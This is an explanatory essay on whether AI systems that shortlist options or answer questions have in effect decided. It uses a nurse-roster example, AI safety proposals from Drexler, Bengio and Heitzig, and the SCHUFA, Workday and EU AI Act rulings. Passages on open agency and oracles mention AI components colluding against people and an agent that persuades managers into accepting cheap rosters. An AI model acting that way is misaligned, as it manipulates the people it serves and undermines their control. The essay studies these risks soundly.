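Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes dividing the work among several AI systems. In his "open agency" model, a person states a goal, and different generators produce varied plans. Independent critics evaluate and compare them to help with the choice. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with limits on time and money, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions. He thinks this suits large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, and that a single agent is often fine for driving a car.

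The model improves on Karnofsky's tool because no single system both produces and judges the list. If one generator tends to produce cheap rosters, another may produce rosters with more rest, and a critic can identify the burden the cheap ones place on staff. Plans also have to be clear enough for other systems to carry out, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate to reject.

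But critics that only compare plans can't add an option that no generator proposed. They add another round of elimination before the person sees any plans. To find omissions, a critic would have to propose alternatives itself, which would make it another generator.

More generators help only if they miss different things. Suppose each of five generators misses half of the good options. If they miss them independently, all five will miss only one good option in 32. But if similar training makes all five miss the same 40% of the good options, adding more generators of the same kind won't recover those. The drill study gives some reason to expect such shared gaps, since models from three companies all named the same five brands.

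Drexler relies heavily on deliberate diversity, which he argues can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to cooperate against people. But systems that can't collude can still have the same gaps in their training data. His model also describes roles rather than separate machines, so one large model could in principle fill them all. A hospital that wanted generators that miss different options would need them to use different data or search methods, and ideally would also get a list from an experienced person.

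A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objects to the proposal's expectation that a system made of many parts will accept new goals easily. Corporations and ant colonies also have many parts, and their goals can be very hard to change. The commenter suggests examining particular designs before assuming that they will be easy to redirect. This matters for the manager, whose power to change her request is of little use if the generators and critics keep favouring the old goal.

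Two generators can help the manager estimate how many acceptable rosters she hasn't seen. Suppose each lists 20 acceptable rosters and four appear on both lists. The second generator found a fifth of the first one's rosters. If the two search independently, the second has probably found about a fifth of all the acceptable rosters, which suggests that there are about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in the next catch. But if similar training makes 16 of the 20 rosters appear on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of only 25. The manager would then conclude that she had seen nearly all the acceptable rosters, even though both generators had missed the same ones.

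## Whether the system that narrows counts as having decided

Suppose a program offers a ward manager five rosters, all of which give one nurse six night shifts in a row. The manager picks one, and the nurse asks who decided on the six nights. The manager says every option had them, and the vendor says its program only makes suggestions. Both are telling the truth, because "who decided?" combines several questions.

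Three of the four questions are familiar: how much each stage eliminated, how far a different program or manager would have changed the result, and whose goal the result serves. The fourth is who has to answer for the result. Unlike bits, responsibility isn't divided between the stages, so the hospital can be fully responsible for buying the program without asking how it treats night shifts, and the manager fully responsible for accepting a list that she could see was bad. The program can't be held responsible, so the fourth question is about the people who built, bought and used it. The answer also depends on what they could have known. The manager could see the six nights, but only the vendor could easily have checked whether there were thousands of rosters without them.

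### Three hard cases

The four questions can have different answers even in simple cases.

| | Random draw of five rosters from a million | Sieve that removes only illegal rosters | Adviser who lists one good roster and four absurd ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who eliminates most? | The draw | The sieve | The adviser |
| Who has most influence? | The draw on which roster, the manager on what kind | The manager | The adviser |
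| Whose goal? | The manager's | The lawmakers', then the manager's | Depends on how the adviser chose the good one |
| Who answers for the result? | The manager and whoever chose to draw at random | The manager, and the vendor for any errors in the sieve | Both |

When the five rosters are drawn at random, a new draw would almost certainly give the ward a different final roster. A new manager with unrelated tastes would pick a different one from the same five only four times out of five, so by this measure the draw has slightly more influence than the manager. But people who ask who decided usually care about what kind of rosters the ward gets. Over several years, a new manager could change that, for example by choosing rosters with more free weekends or fewer split shifts, whereas replacing one random draw with another would not.

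A filter that removes only illegal rosters does nearly all the eliminating if the count starts from all possible rosters, but a law-abiding manager without it would lose only time. If the law requires 11 hours of rest between shifts and the filter is set to require 12, it also removes legal rosters, and the vendor has in effect added a rule of its own.

Any sensible manager would pick the same entry from the adviser's list of five, so the manager's pick is entirely predictable and contributes none of the 2.3 bits that a choice among five can carry. If there were 40 acceptable rosters, the adviser contributed all 5.3 bits of the choice among them. The manager can still refuse the list, but that yes-or-no decision contributes at most one bit. The adviser may still have served her well, if the good roster is the one she would have chosen from the 40 herself.

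### Does acting on an oracle's answers make it an agent?

AI safety researchers have a version of this dispute about whether an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, becomes an *agent* when people act on its answers. An agent here is a system that selects its outputs to bring about some outcome.

The best argument that narrowing the options isn't deciding applies to systems whose answers don't depend on how people will use them. Suppose managers start refusing rosters with too few free weekends. An agent with the goal of a low wage bill will look for another cheap roster that they will accept, or for a more persuasive description of the same one. An oracle that estimates what a roster will cost gives the same figure whatever the manager plans to do with it. The figure affects what the manager does, as a thermometer reading affects what people wear, but the oracle doesn't choose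 the figure for that effect.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base a proposal on this distinction. They describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but it gains a preference if its designers artificially count one class twice as heavily as another. They argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control.

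Their "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own and very limited means of acting. One part generates theories that explain a body of data, and another uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It has no memory from one question to the next, and its training doesn't reward it for anything that happens in the world. Ideally each question has a single correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. (In practice, a neural network only approximates that probability.)

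The opposing argument starts with Tallinn's point that a trivial program could carry out whatever Karnofsky's tool reported. Most people would call that combination an agent. If a person would carry out exactly the same reports, the same things happen, so it is hard to see why replacing the program with a person would remove the agency. This matters even if people aren't perfectly obedient, and experiments have found that they often follow even bad advice.

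Bengio and colleagues concede much of this in the 2025 paper. They accept that one can view an oracle as an agent that acts through its users, and that some of the risks could return if users ask for plans. A system that samples plans likely to succeed may behave much like one that maximises a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plan may depend on a loophole in them. A user could also build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and reporting the result.

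The thermometer comparison suits questions like "What will this roster cost?", whose answers don't depend on what anyone wants. But a shortlist answers "Which rosters should I consider?", which requires some criterion, so the comparison doesn't fit a program that searches for cheap rosters. The argument from compliance, in turn, applies only when the person complies. If different managers choose different rosters from the same list for their own reasons, the program isn't acting through them in any strong sense. And if a manager stops using the program, a fixed search for cheap rosters does nothing to win her back, though a program that its vendor trains on what managers accept might.

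### Proving that a predictor has no stake

The Scientist AI proposal has since acquired a formal argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes that its predictions bring about. Their main requirement is that training never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

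$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

To find $R$, group the possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

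They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and $C$ to be small because training has no signal that favours those errors. This is plausible, but the bound is only as good as the estimates of $C$ and $R$, and for part of the design the paper gives requirements rather than a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it states that people could still use the predictor inside an agentic system. So even if the argument succeeds, it addresses only whether the predictor has hidden goals. Users can still supply goals of their own, as when a hospital asks an honest predictor for the cheapest roster its nurses will tolerate.

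### When several answers would come true

Even an honest predictor can have to choose between accurate answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, they lose interest and 10% turns out to be right. If it says 90%, they invest and 90% turns out to be right. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. Whichever of the three the oracle reports, it has made a decision about her company.

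Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users could ask what would happen if the answer had no effect, for instance because somebody deleted it unread. Heitzig objects that this premise is false once the founder reads the answer, so the forecast doesn't describe the founder's actual situation. In the 2026 design, the software around the predictor chooses among the self-consistent answers, using criteria that people can audit.

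Heitzig would remove the choice instead of the influence. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set:

1. Take any set of probabilities $C$ that the oracle might report. A reader may narrow it to any smaller set $C'$ and act on that.
2. Let $f(C')$ be the probability of success if the reader acts on $C'$.
3. Report the smallest set for which

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

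Every way of narrowing the answer then leads to a probability that the answer already includes. Heitzig proves that a smallest set with this property always exists and is never empty. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary estimate.

For simple questions, he restricts the answer to an interval. Under a mild assumption, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the value where repeated forecasts would settle. If the start-up would have a 50% chance with no forecast, and repeated forecasts would settle at 10%, the oracle reports 10% to 50%.

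That answer omits 80% and 90%, although both would come true if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but here the interval would have to stretch from 10% to at least 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder. In either version, the outcome still depends on which part of the range she and her investors act on.

A shortlist raises the same problem whenever there are more acceptable options than it can hold. If 40 rosters are acceptable and the screen shows five, something has to determine which five. A published rule, such as showing the five with the fewest split shifts, would leave the program no discretion. The rule would still influence the result, but the staff could see it and argue about it.

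### A credit score as a decision

Courts have had to say who decided in cases where neither the company that narrowed the options nor the one that used the result accepted the whole decision as its own. The leading European example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients make the actual decisions.

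EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule would not cover the production of a credit score if only the bank using the score counted as deciding. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

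The Court also worried that if the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Oddly, the same score could therefore be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically but only evidence when another weighs it carefully. In terms of the four questions, the Court assigned a duty to explain based on influence, without considering SCHUFA's goals.

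The judgment was about scores, but its reasoning seems to apply to a shortlist of people too. Suppose a program cuts 1,000 job applicants to five, and a recruiter interviews all five with an open mind. She decides which of the five gets the job. The program's cut was final for the other 995, because no person considered them.

### Workday and the employer's agent

A similar question has come up in the United States under the law of agency. A legal agent acts on behalf of somebody else and needs no goals of its own, which is nearly the opposite of what "agent" means in AI safety.

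Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that use hiring software from Workday, and they all rejected him. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The hour is weak evidence, since an automatic mailing could also send out a human decision at that time. He sued Workday in February 2023, arguing among other things that it acted as an agent of the employers. Workday says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*.

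In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, including the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She allowed the disparate impact claims, which allege that the software disadvantages some groups more than others, whether or not anyone meant it to.

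The case has since moved forward, but the main question remains undecided. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, Lin largely denied another motion to dismiss it. Claims under California law and the federal disability law can proceed, including an allegation that the software uses gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

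The case is still before a federal court in Northern California, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, and Workday denies the allegations. Lin's rulings found the allegations strong enough to pursue but did not decide whether they are true. If Mobley wins, a company could be liable for what its filter does to applicants even if it intended no particular outcome for them and an employer made the final choice.

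### What the EU counts as preparation

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including analysing and filtering job applications, and attaches duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties apply even if no rejected applicant sues. But the Act exempts systems that meet one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes in full. One covers "a preparatory task" to an assessment. A shortlist seems at first to fit that description, since it prepares the recruiter's choice.

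The European Commission reads the exemption much more narrowly. Its *Employment* page lists a tool that gives recruiters their "top 5 candidates" as high-risk because it is a primary input to their decision, even though they can override the ranking or add to it. The exempt examples include software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership, organises CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews. None of these ranks or drops applicants by merit. The database is the least clear case, because a search that puts some CVs at the top has begun to rank them.

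Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the Commission's draft guidelines take the same approach. A tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one. The law firm Freshfields adds that a preparatory component of a larger system avoids high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

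Who is subject to the cut matters much more than its size. An AI that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker at her own request is outside the recruitment category, even if it filters out thousands of them. The Commission also treats some shift schedulers as high-risk, such as one that ranks workers by punctuality and customer ratings and gives the best shifts to those at the top. A roster program that assigned nurses' shifts this way would presumably be high-risk too, however many rosters it showed the manager.

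ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 postponed these duties for employers from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Five acceptable options and a free pick

Each of these rules attaches legal consequences to the narrowing stage on a different ground. Under the SCHUFA judgment, they depend on how strongly the lender relies on the score. Mobley's case concerns people the software allegedly rejected, and the AI Act distinguishes mere preparation from material influence. None of these rules determines who made the choice when a manager sees five acceptable rosters and freely picks the third.

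"Reliance" can mean depending on a system's output or following its recommendation. The manager depended completely on the list, because she could pick only what was on it, but she didn't follow any recommendation. With a credit score the two go together, since a bank that relies on a low score refuses the loan. The program had a material influence on the result, but so would a colleague who suggested five good rosters, and nobody would say the colleague had decided.

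A reasonable approach is to ask who decided each feature of the roster separately. The manager decided whatever differs among the five. If only the third roster gave the nurse six nights in a row, the manager chose that for her. If all five did, the program decided it before the manager saw the list, and the vendor and the hospital should explain why. The manager still shares the responsibility if she noticed the six nights and could have asked for another list. If all of the million legal rosters include the six nights because the ward has too few nurses, neither the program nor the manager decided it, and the nurse should ask whoever sets the staffing budget.
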